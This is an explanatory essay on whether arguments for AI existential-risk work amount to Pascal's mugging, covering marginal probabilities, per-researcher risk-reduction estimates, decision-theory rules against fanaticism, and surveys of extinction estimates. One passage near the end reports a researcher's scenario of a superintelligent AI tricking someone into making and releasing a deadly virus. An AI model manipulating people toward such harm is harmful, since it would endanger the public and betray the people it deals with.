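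People were already using the term loosely in 2014. In *What do you mean by Pascal's mugging?*, XiXiDu (2014) put some examples to readers of the forum LessWrong. The person who wrote the top reply said that none of them qualified, and complained that "Pascal's mugging" had become a generic name for anything very unlikely with a very large impact. Yudkowsky has said he regrets inventing the term. He thinks people now use it for the feeling of being mugged when a charity describes high stakes, whether or not the probability is low.

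### High stakes with ordinary probabilities

Yudkowsky replied to the charge in 2009 in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, where he argued that Pascal's wager fails for reasons other than the size of the reward. A large payoff doesn't show that its probability is small, or that some opposite possibility cancels the payoff out.

This is right, with one qualification. A mugger chooses his number to win the argument, so a bigger promise is a reason to trust him less. Nobody chose the number of people alive today for that purpose, but estimates of the future population are more open to suspicion because a defender can pick one from a range of 10¹⁴ to 10⁵² lives.

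Yudkowsky also rejects arguments about existential risk that multiply tiny probabilities by large impacts. If an action has only a minute chance of affecting the fate of the world, he expects people can find another with a much better chance. So he defends work on AI while agreeing with the critics that nobody should pay the mugger.

Others answer with current estimates of the risk. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people in AI safety told its author the chance of human extinction in the next decade was 10%, 20%, 50% or sometimes even 99%. None of them gave a probability like one in a sextillion and argued that it still mattered because septillions of people might live later. The author's own reluctant guess is 1%. In September 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone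 within ten years at above 10%. People who work on a danger are more likely than others to believe in it, so these figures could be far too high. But they would have to be too high by many orders of magnitude for the risk itself to be Pascalian.

A comment beneath the essay points out that critics of longtermism are often thinking of a different probability, the chance that the future will contain septillions of people. A high risk of extinction makes such a future less likely, which strengthens their criticism. The reply that cites current estimates therefore defends work to protect people alive today, but not the claim about tiny reductions in risk.

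Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (2026) contains a milder form of the charge: once extinction enters a risk calculation, almost any sacrifice to prevent it seems tolerable. This happens if people decide based on the stakes before discussing the probability. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell writes that he often can't tell whether philosophers who dismiss AI risk think it is negligible, or think that people should ignore it even though it isn't. Only the second position is related to Pascal's mugging.

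### Thornley's coin

p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Elliott Thornley, who uses decision theory to design safer AI agents, argued in April 2026 that a high p(doom) is no defence against the charge. His example is a coin that God will flip at the end of time. If it lands heads, everyone goes to heaven, and if it lands tails, everyone goes to hell. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. You give him one chance in a bajillion of telling the truth, and he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. When you protest that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he says it can't be one, because the probability of hell is 50%.

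That would not persuade many people to pay. Hell is a serious possibility, but your wallet almost certainly has no effect on it. What counts is the marginal probability, the amount by which your action changes the probability of the outcome:

marginal probability = P(catastrophe if you do nothing) − P(catastrophe if you act)

Let b be the baseline probability of hell and q the probability that the stranger is telling the truth. If you refuse, the probability of hell is b. If you pay, it is (1 − q) × b, because paying helps only if he is honest. The marginal probability, meaning the amount by which paying reduces the risk, is therefore q × b, which here is half of one in a bajillion. Paying saves five people from hell in expectation. Raising b from 50% to 100% would only double that number, whereas q could be smaller by any factor.

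No one can reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe by more than p(doom) itself, so a minute p(doom), such as one in a trillion, would be enough to show that AI safety is Pascalian. A high p(doom) leaves the question open, because a person's work might still reduce it by only a minute amount. The calculation must also subtract any chance that the work makes a catastrophe more likely.

Thornley does not think AI safety is a mugging. He considers the outcome still undecided, and thinks you are at most about four degrees of separation from the people who will shape it, such as presidents and the heads of AI companies. Being able to influence them through a short chain of people is a reason to expect much better odds than one in a bajillion, but it doesn't establish what the odds are. If you have a one-in-ten chance of changing the next person's mind at each of four steps, your chance of persuading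 the decision-maker is 10⁻⁴. If the chance at each step is one in a hundred, the result is 10⁻⁸. Even a decision-maker who agrees with you may fail to prevent a catastrophe.

### Votes, engines and asteroids

Defenders of AI safety often compare it with voting. The chance of casting the deciding vote among n voters is roughly k/n, where k lies between 1 and 10 depending on how close the race is. Suppose the better party would make each of n people $500 better off. A vote is then worth k/n × n × $500 = k × $500 to the population as a whole, however large the electorate. In a country with more than ten million voters, the chance of deciding the result is below one in a million, yet few people think that a public-spirited voter has fallen for a mugging. (Some vote to keep up a democratic norm, and they don't need this calculation.)

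Gregory Lewis makes the comparison with aviation in *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* (2022). A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and he puts the risk of a fatal crash from engine failure at under one in a million flights. Airliners still carry more than one engine and can land if one fails. Pilots practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. A pilot who skipped this planning would probably cope anyway, so each precaution removes only part of the risk. People regard these precautions as diligence. Astronomers likewise search for asteroids that could destroy the planet, although the chance of an impact is only about one in a million to one in ten million per century.

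Lewis concludes that nobody should raise the mugging objection against probabilities of one in a million or more, a threshold he considers very conservative. A probability of 10⁻¹⁰ seems to him "reasonably pascalian", and he leaves open whether something like 10⁻⁶⁰ calls for different rules.

Aviation differs from AI in a way that favours the critics. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so a precaution that prevents one crash in ten million flights will save passengers before long, and people can check its value against the record. An AI catastrophe would happen once, and someone who lowers its probability by one in a million will almost certainly have changed nothing. A voter will almost certainly change nothing either, so that alone can't make a choice Pascalian. But the voter knows how elections work, and there is no comparable record of averted AI catastrophes. For this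 reason, one commenter on Lewis's essay would accept even a one-in-a-trillion chance based on good asteroid data, but would distrust a similar figure that someone had made up.

### What one person's work might be worth

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. He writes that if together they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, since 8.3 billion people are alive and 0.001 × 8.3 billion is 8.3 million. If the risk were 10% and mathematicians removed a thousandth of it, they would save 830,000 lives in expectation.

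Gowers counts only people alive now. If a thousand mathematicians shared the achievement equally, each would have lowered the probability by one in a million, saving 8,300 lives in expectation. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* calls a one-in-a-million reduction a microdoom and values it at $40 million, because saving a life through global health charities costs about $5,000. The next table multiplies several reductions by the present population and, separately, by Bostrom's lowest estimate for the future.

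| Reduction in the probability of extinction | Present lives saved, in expectation | Future lives saved, if there would be 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 million | 10¹³ |
| 1 in a million | 8,300 | 10¹⁰ |
| 1 in 100 million | 83 | 100 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.83 | 1 million |
| 1 in a quadrillion (Balfour's pint) | 0.0000083 | 10 |

Estimates of what one career achieves are very rough. One model in *Microdooms* assumes that 100,000 people could together cut the risk by 20 percentage points, with each newcomer adding less than the one before. One formula that fits these assumptions is 0.2 × ln(n)/ln(100,000), where n is the number of people in the field. When n is 350, an extra person adds 49 microdooms, which matches the published result. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) puts the field at about 2,000 people, which lowers the figure to about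 nine. Because the 20-point total is assumed, the model mostly shows how to divide it among the people in the field.

The 2026 estimates use less optimistic assumptions. In the pessimistic case, the whole field has a 1% chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point. Divided among 10,000 researchers, that is an expected reduction of 10⁻⁸ each. In the middle case, a field of 2,500 researchers has a 50% chance of a five-point cut, or 10⁻⁵ each. These figures are averages, and they overstate what the next researcher would add. As a comment on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* explains, 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have.

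One test of whether the argument is Pascalian is whether it depends on future generations. The same 2026 estimates put the cost of saving a life at £2,500, so giving away £3,000 a year saves 1.2 lives a year, or 48 over forty years. A career in AI safety saves as many present lives in expectation if it lowers the probability of extinction by 48 ÷ 8.3 billion, or about six in a billion. Above that threshold, the argument works without counting future people. Well below it, for example at Lewis's 10⁻¹⁰, a career saves less than one present life in expectation and looks worthwhile only because the future is vast. "Pascalian" is then a fair description, as it is for Balfour's pint. The published estimates for one researcher are above the threshold, but the pessimistic one is only narrowly above it, and a tenfold error would put it below.

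### Individuals, groups and governments

Many small reductions in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose 10,000 people each lower the risk by one in a million and their effects add up. Together they lower it by one percentage point, which saves an expected 83 million present lives. If each of them decided not to act because one in a million is too small to matter, the whole reduction would be lost. Lewis makes the same point about crossing the road. Failing to look both ways once carries only a minute risk of injury, but a lifetime of not looking carries a considerable one. He therefore suggests that his threshold should apply to any reasonable way of grouping the actions.

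Considering many contributions together doesn't strengthen the mugger's case. If he is lying, handing over 10,000 wallets achieves as little as handing over one, so the chance that the whole collection does any good is still tiny. Votes are different, because enough of them do elect a government. AI safety research falls somewhere between these cases. In the pessimistic estimate above, there is a 99% chance that the whole field achieves nothing, and researchers' contributions add up only in the remaining 1% of cases. But a 1% chance that the field succeeds is far too high to be Pascalian. Yudkowsky draws a similar line. Each extra dollar given to a large project adds only slightly to its chance of success, and he considers the reasoning Pascalian only when the entire project has a tiny chance and someone uses the payoff to end the discussion.

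A government can get from "the risk is high" to "we can reduce it" much more easily than one person can. The United States can regulate AI companies, pay for research and negotiate with other countries, although its rivals may carry on regardless. Gowers reports that Jacob Tsimerman, the mathematician who founded the institute, expects that an international treaty slowing AI development would do far more for safety than mathematics, especially in the short term. If a treaty would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, its critics can dispute either number or object to the treaty's drawbacks, but they can't reasonably call it a mugging.

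A private citizen who campaigns for that treaty can take credit for only part of the percentage-point reduction. If their efforts raise the chance of its adoption by one in 10,000, they lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, which is about as good as the careers described above. If they raise it by only one in a hundred million, the risk falls by one in ten billion, and the case for campaigning again depends on counting people who have not been born.

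## Rules for setting tiny probabilities aside

In expected utility theory, no probability is too small to matter, because a large enough payoff can always make up for it. That is why Pascal gives up his wallet in Bostrom's story. Philosophers call this implication fanaticism, the view that even a tiny probability of a large enough good beats any certain modest good. Several proposals aim to avoid it, some by changing the rule for choosing and others by changing the probabilities that go into the rule. All of them can justify refusing the mugger, but they differ in what they imply for work on AI risk.

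### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities involved. He argues that people who maximise expected utility will sometimes needlessly end up, with high probability, poor and close to death. One of his examples is the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on:

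EU = 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

An expected utility maximiser would give up any finite amount to play the St. Petersburg game, although the chance of winning at least 1,024 units is only one in 512. Monton calls the rule of neglecting very small probabilities Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in a letter of 1714.

Suppose the threshold is one in a million. The story Bostrom's mugger tells has a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, so his offer is set aside, however large a reward he promises.

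The rule causes problems when people share a task. If a million donors each lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion, together they lower it by one in a thousand. But each donor's contribution is a thousand times smaller than the threshold, so under the rule they would all ignore it. Dividing time into short periods causes the same problem. A risk of 1% per century is about one in five billion per minute, so someone who decided minute by minute could ignore it forever.

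One way out, as Lewis suggested, is to apply the threshold to everything the donors do together. Zhao supports thinking on this larger scale in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, arguing that when we consider the whole series of decisions a choice belongs to, all but the most risk-averse of us would prefer to maximise expected value every time. This seems most convincing when the series is long relative to the odds against success. Someone who takes a million independent one-in-a-million chances has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, but someone who pays a million muggers like Bostrom's has about one chance in ten billion of ever seeing a reward.

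Another option is to apply the threshold to outcomes, ignoring only those that are themselves very unlikely. If extinction has a probability of 10%, it stays far above the threshold whether or not one donor contributes, so a one-in-a-billion change in that probability still counts. This rule excludes Bostrom's mugger but not Thornley's, because in Thornley's case hell already has a probability of 50% and the wallet only changes that figure slightly. So the rule doesn't exclude AI safety work, but it also can't exclude a mugger who ties his story to a catastrophe that people already think likely.

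A rule that ignores outcomes below a probability threshold also depends on how finely the outcomes are described. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine an even chance of ten years of happy life. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If each way counts as a separate outcome, the rule gives the chance no value. Their alternative, tail discounting, ranks the outcomes from worst to best, removes a small amount of probability from each end, and takes the expected value of the rest, using the removed parts only to break ties. Tail discounting still counts a 10% risk of extinction, however many ways extinction could happen.

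Any sharp cut-off produces odd results near the threshold. Under tail discounting, a chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one life. The rule also doesn't eliminate long shots, because with a threshold of 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a vast enough payoff still beats any sure thing. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude unlikely possibilities become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version either gives verdicts much like the fanatical ones or produces circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help.

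### Putting a ceiling on value

A different repair leaves the probabilities alone and limits how good an outcome can be. As an illustration, let the utility of saving n lives be:

U(n) = n × K/(n + K), with K = 10 billion

The first few lives count for almost exactly one unit each. Ten billion lives count for five billion units, 10¹⁶ lives count for just under ten billion, and no number of lives counts for more than ten billion. If a mugger's promise has a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of being kept, its expected value is therefore at most a millionth of a life. Five dollars' worth of bednets is better, because it saves about a thousandth of a life.

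With the same ceiling, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth at most 10,000 lives, however many people the future might hold. That is a lot for one career, but without the ceiling, Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives would make the same reduction worth ten billion lives. Under the ceiling, a reduction of less than one in ten billion is worth less than one life. The ceiling therefore removes the astronomical claims and leaves most of the case that rests on people alive now. The choice of K is arbitrary, and a big enough K would bring the astronomical claims back.

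Utilitarians have a more basic objection. They think helping a million people is a million times as good as helping one, and that this proportionality holds for any number of people. Beckstead and Thomas note that caring about equality, or giving priority to the worst off, doesn't automatically put an upper limit on value either.

They also describe what a ceiling does to ordinary judgements. If enough good things happened long ago in distant galaxies, the universe may already be close to its maximum value. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would then achieve almost nothing. A ceiling can also make us far too cautious. Consider these bets on a fair coin:

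| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Bet B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If 10¹⁰ happy years are already close to the ceiling, the extra years in bet B are worth less than a second of misery, and A is the better bet.

Yudkowsky's mugger threatens deaths instead of promising rewards, so refusing him requires a limit on how bad outcomes can be as well as on how good they can be. A limit on badness is harder to accept because, as Beckstead and Thomas point out, further years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad as they add up.

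Ordinary risk aversion can't replace these limits. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious person replaces the probability p with a weight r(p), which could be p². The mugger's probability of 10⁻¹⁶ then gets a weight of 10⁻³², which he can offset by offering a reward 10¹⁶ times larger.

### Making large claims harder to believe

The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the probabilities instead. Only a few people can ever be solely responsible for the fate of N others, so a person picked at random from everyone who exists has roughly a 1/N chance of being in that position. When a mugger says that N lives depend on you, Hanson would therefore divide the probability of the mugger's story by N. If that probability was c before the division, and c does not depend on N, the expected number of lives at stake is (c/N) × N = c, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger N.

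Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty in *Pascal's Muggle*. If c were 1, the offer would still be worth a whole life, which is far more than the five dollars the mugger wants. He therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complicated hypotheses. The weight the mugger's offer deserves is then proportional to the evidence he can produce, regardless of how many lives he mentions.

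Yudkowsky worries that this could make some truths impossible to believe. In his story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. When the victim says there isn't enough evidence, the mugger opens a fiery portal in the sky, but the victim still refuses. Starting from a probability of one in a googolplex, he would need about 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, and it is always more likely that his neurons misfired than that he received that much. Later, a colleague shows him simple equations that perfectly explain dark energy. He rejects those too, because if they were true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, which would give people on Earth today too much influence.

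For the universe astronomers observe, the penalty is far smaller. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that about 10¹¹ humans have lived so far. The starting probability that these humans decide the fate of the rest is around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming it takes about 226 bits of evidence, since 2²²⁶ is roughly 10⁶⁸, and he thinks our ordinary experience of life on Earth can supply them. On this view, the penalty blocks the mugger's argument without undermining the case for work on existential risk.

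It is less clear that the experience of living on Earth is enough. What you see around you is good evidence that you live early in human history, but you would see the same things if humanity were about to die out, so it can't show that 10⁸⁰ centuries lie ahead. If the penalty applies to that claim as well, evidence from physics and astronomy has to supply the 226 bits, and the argument from a vast future might fail. The case for protecting the 8.3 billion people alive now would weaken very little, because we have direct evidence that they exist and many people share the responsibility for them.

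*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends such penalties as the most promising way to justify refusing a mugger, but accepts that they won't rule out every long-shot gamble.

### Shrinking rough estimates

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks the mistake comes earlier, when someone treats a guess as a measurement. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) illustrates this with a website that ranks beers after adding ten imaginary reviews, averaging 3.66, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores about 4.0, while one with a hundred scores about 4.9.

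Karnofsky applies the same idea to charities. Suppose your experience of what actions usually achieve follows a normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody then estimates that a particular action is worth X, and the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of s. Averaging the two, with more weight on whichever is more precise, gives:

adjusted value = X/(1 + s²)

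Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. For a mugger, Karnofsky assumes that the error is as large as the claim itself, so s = X and the adjusted value is X/(1 + X²). The last column of this table uses that assumption:

| Claimed value X | Error of 1 | Error of 3 | Error equal to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 0.001 |

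When the error grows with the claim, a larger promise is worth less. By contrast, even a 99.99% chance that an estimate of X is worthless leaves a value of 0.0001X, which still rises as the mugger raises his number. How much a claim is discounted depends heavily on the assumed error. With a fixed error of 1, a claim of 1,000 keeps half its value.

Karnofsky was objecting not only to Pascal's mugging but also to people who told GiveWell that charities trying to prevent extinction must be the best because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. His adjustment doesn't exclude these charities, since it discounts an estimate less when the evidence is better. If a hundred independent estimates all put an action's value at 10, each with an error of 10, their combined error is 1 and the adjusted value is 5, up from 0.099 for a single estimate. Estimates of what AI safety work achieves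 are probably far less independent than that, because people in the field read and borrow from one another.

Toby Ord objected, in the comments on the post, that a normal distribution is the wrong starting point for cases like the mugger's. It assigns a probability below 10⁻²³ to an action being worth 10 standard deviations, which almost rules that out before anyone looks at the evidence. If a few actions really are thousands of times better than most, someone using this model would wrongly dismiss them too. Ord also thought that Karnofsky had only shown how to calculate expected value properly. Amodei answered that expected value can be the right goal but a poor working method, because people so often get the explicit calculation wrong.

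### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas show that every repair to the rule for choosing has a drawback. In their example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability of getting them by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal.

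| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²² |

After 50,000 swaps, you die that night. A theory of how to value such tickets must be reckless, timid or intransitive. Under a reckless theory (Beckstead and Thomas's term for nearly the same thing as "fanatical"), you are right to end up with the last ticket. Under a timid theory, some swap is not worth making, however much the devil adds to the payoff. Under an intransitive theory, each ticket is better than the one before, yet the last is not better than the first.

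The repairs give very different results here. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million accepts 13,808 swaps and refuses the next, by which time death is almost certain anyway. Someone whose utility for y years is y/(y + 1,000) stops after six swaps, with a 99.4% chance of a million years. That seems much more sensible, but it means turning down ten million years, or any larger number, to avoid an extra risk of 0.1%. The leverage penalty and Karnofsky's adjustment don't help, because they are reasons to doubt the devil, and the story stipulates that the tickets are genuine. A person who had no doubts would still take every swap.

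Beckstead and Thomas have another argument against timidity. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of setting off a device that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer redesigns the device to save 10,000, except that 1% of the time it goes off, it malfunctions and saves only 999. That is clearly an improvement. The next design saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. After a thousand such improvements, the device saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with a probability of 9.9% and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can imply that this is no better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000, although every step was an improvement.

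Recklessness also has serious drawbacks. Someone who would give up any guaranteed finite lifespan for a tiny chance of a long enough life must also give it up for the same tiny chance of living forever, which leads back to Pascal's wager. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. If they were reckless, they would probably use almost all their resources to search for it, even though they could have built a utopia instead.

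Recklessness may also be hard to avoid even if you are unsure whether it is right. Suppose you give some credence to several moral theories and combine them by adding their utilities, each with a positive weight. If even one theory has no upper limit on utility, the total has none either, and your choices become reckless. Beckstead and Thomas consider this a possible objection to combining theories this way.

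### The case for accepting fanaticism

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) concludes that the fanatical option is the most plausible one left. Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper starts with a donor who has £1,500. Spending it on mosquito nets will very probably save a life. The donor could instead fund a project that aims to keep valuable lives going indefinitely in computer simulations of brains, which is probably physically impossible. Most people would buy the nets, even though the project has a very high expected value.

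Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse conclusions than accepting it. Like Beckstead and Thomas, he thinks rejecting it forces us to turn down attractive trades. He argues that we must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or base the choice between them on absurdly small differences in probability. On his account, what we should do today can then depend on events in ancient Egypt that nobody can affect. We may also have to prefer a safe option to a gamble while knowing that we would prefer the gamble whatever we learned.

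These are good reasons to doubt that any simple rule will remove fanaticism. But they don't make a mugger's story more probable, and a fanatic would still keep the five dollars if they thought another use of the money had better prospects. According to another *Summary* of the paper, Greaves and MacAskill count objections to fanaticism among the strongest against strong longtermism, and cite Wilkinson in reply.

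Fanaticism is an awkward basis for supporting AI safety, however. A donor who accepts it has to compare AI safety with every other long shot, including the brain simulations. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that AI safety might still do well in that comparison, because a civilisation that survives and flourishes is better placed to achieve any enormous good that turns out to be possible. But the donor would then be supporting AI safety mainly for outcomes that almost certainly won't happen.

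### Which rules exclude AI safety work

The next table shows the result of applying each rule to two of the previous section's estimates for a single researcher, the middle one (a reduction of one in 100,000) and the pessimistic one (a reduction of one in 100 million). The calculations assume a 10% risk of extinction from AI.

| Rule | Bostrom's mugger | Reduction of 1 in 100,000 | Reduction of 1 in 100 million |
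|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore contributions below one in a million | Excluded | Counts | Excluded |
| Ignore outcomes below one in a million | Excluded | Counts | Counts |
| Cap value at ten billion lives | Worth almost nothing | At most 100,000 lives | At most 100 lives |
| Leverage and complexity penalties | Worth almost nothing | Counts for present people | Counts for present people |
| Karnofsky's adjustment | Worth almost nothing | Depends on the evidence | Depends on the evidence |

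Only a threshold on each person's own contribution excludes the pessimistic researcher outright, and the example of the million donors shows why such a threshold is a bad idea. According to a summary of *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Petra Kosonen argues that even longtermism can survive the discounting of small probabilities. That is plausible if the threshold applies to outcomes. A ceiling or a strict leverage penalty weakens the case for longtermism more, because it directly limits how much the size of the future can count.

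None of the thresholds or ceilings gives a government much reason to ignore AI risk. The one-point cut from the treaty in the previous section is far above any seriously proposed threshold, and with the ceiling used here it would still be worth tens of millions of lives. Karnofsky's adjustment is the hardest to satisfy, because it applies to treaties as much as to researchers. It leaves both sides arguing about how much evidence supports the 10% and the one percentage point.

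## Whether the probabilities can bear the weight put on them

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are guesses with almost no evidence behind them, and that governments should not act on them. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't provide one. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic activity.

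### Three ways to defend a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right. One is induction from past cases, as when an insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who make up the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have compared a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

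A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones happen. They can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how much damage a large one would do. AI has no tested theory of this kind. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but that comparison is much less reliable, and it doesn't address whether people could control such an AI.

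The third way is to trust the forecaster's judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another about existential risks. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on ordinary forecasting questions) put it at 0.38%. Few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent AI.

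A good track record would normally be a reason to trust one forecaster over another, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that it reveals little about rare events. Suppose forecaster F always states the true probability, and forecaster G does the same except that G never goes below 1%. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance, G overestimates it by a factor of 10,000. Yet when the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it takes around a hundred million forecasts before F has a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy. (This assumes that F and G answer different questions. On the same questions, luck affects both alike and about 100,000 would be enough, which is still far more than anyone answers.)

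This is a strong objection to treating 1% as more credible than one in a million, but a weaker one against an estimate of 10%. Someone who gave a 10% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events would expect about ten of them to happen. If the true chance of each was 0.1%, probably none would, and the mistake would be obvious. A forecaster can therefore show that they don't habitually make errors of that size, but not that their skill with elections or epidemics carries over to AI.

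Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people with a high p(doom) may be more inclined to take up forecasting. They accept that biases could also run the other way, but find the arguments for those less persuasive and leave them aside.

### Conclusions reached by reasoning alone

Some sceptics object to the lack of evidence behind any estimate. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, or it starts to resemble a religious one. The essay *red teaming existential risk from ai* criticises people for counting the experts who hold a belief instead of looking for evidence. On this view,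 an argument from premises about intelligence to the death of everyone does not justify any probability, whether 50% or 0.1%.

A demand for direct confirmation is too strong, because nobody will ever confirm a prediction of human extinction, whether from AI or an asteroid. The asteroid estimate also relies on reasoning, but each step uses tested physics.

Some steps in the argument about AI are testable too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a much smarter AI could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks the attempt would probably fail, because making a virus depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of assembly right. Researchers can use harmless organisms to measure how much an AI helps people with difficult laboratory work. The results could make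 Larsen's scenario seem more or less likely, but they would not show whether a future AI would try to kill anyone.

### What the surveys asked

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round of the longest-running survey of AI researchers, conducted by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It had invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023, and about 10% replied.

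AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question has no deadline, and because it covers both outcomes, a person could answer 10% while thinking that extinction is very unlikely. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. A quarter of researchers said 1% or less, and another quarter said 25% or more. Given this spread, the commentator Richard Hanania asks in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* what a non-expert is supposed to do with such numbers.

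Other studies have used different respondents or a different question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard almost the same question. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet's poll of Nordic researchers and experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked AI models the AI Impacts question.

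| Who answered | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, late 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, late 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same | Median between 40% and 60% |
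| 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction or comparable loss of control before 2050 | From "low" to 60–80%; some would not estimate |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| 241 language models | Same as for AI researchers | Median 10% |

The Harvard audience's median estimate was about ten times the researchers' 2023 median, probably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend an event about existential risk. The Delphi experts were considering far smaller disasters, so their answers don't support any particular probability of extinction. The language models don't provide independent confirmation either, because they were trained on human-written text that probably includes reports of the earlier surveys.

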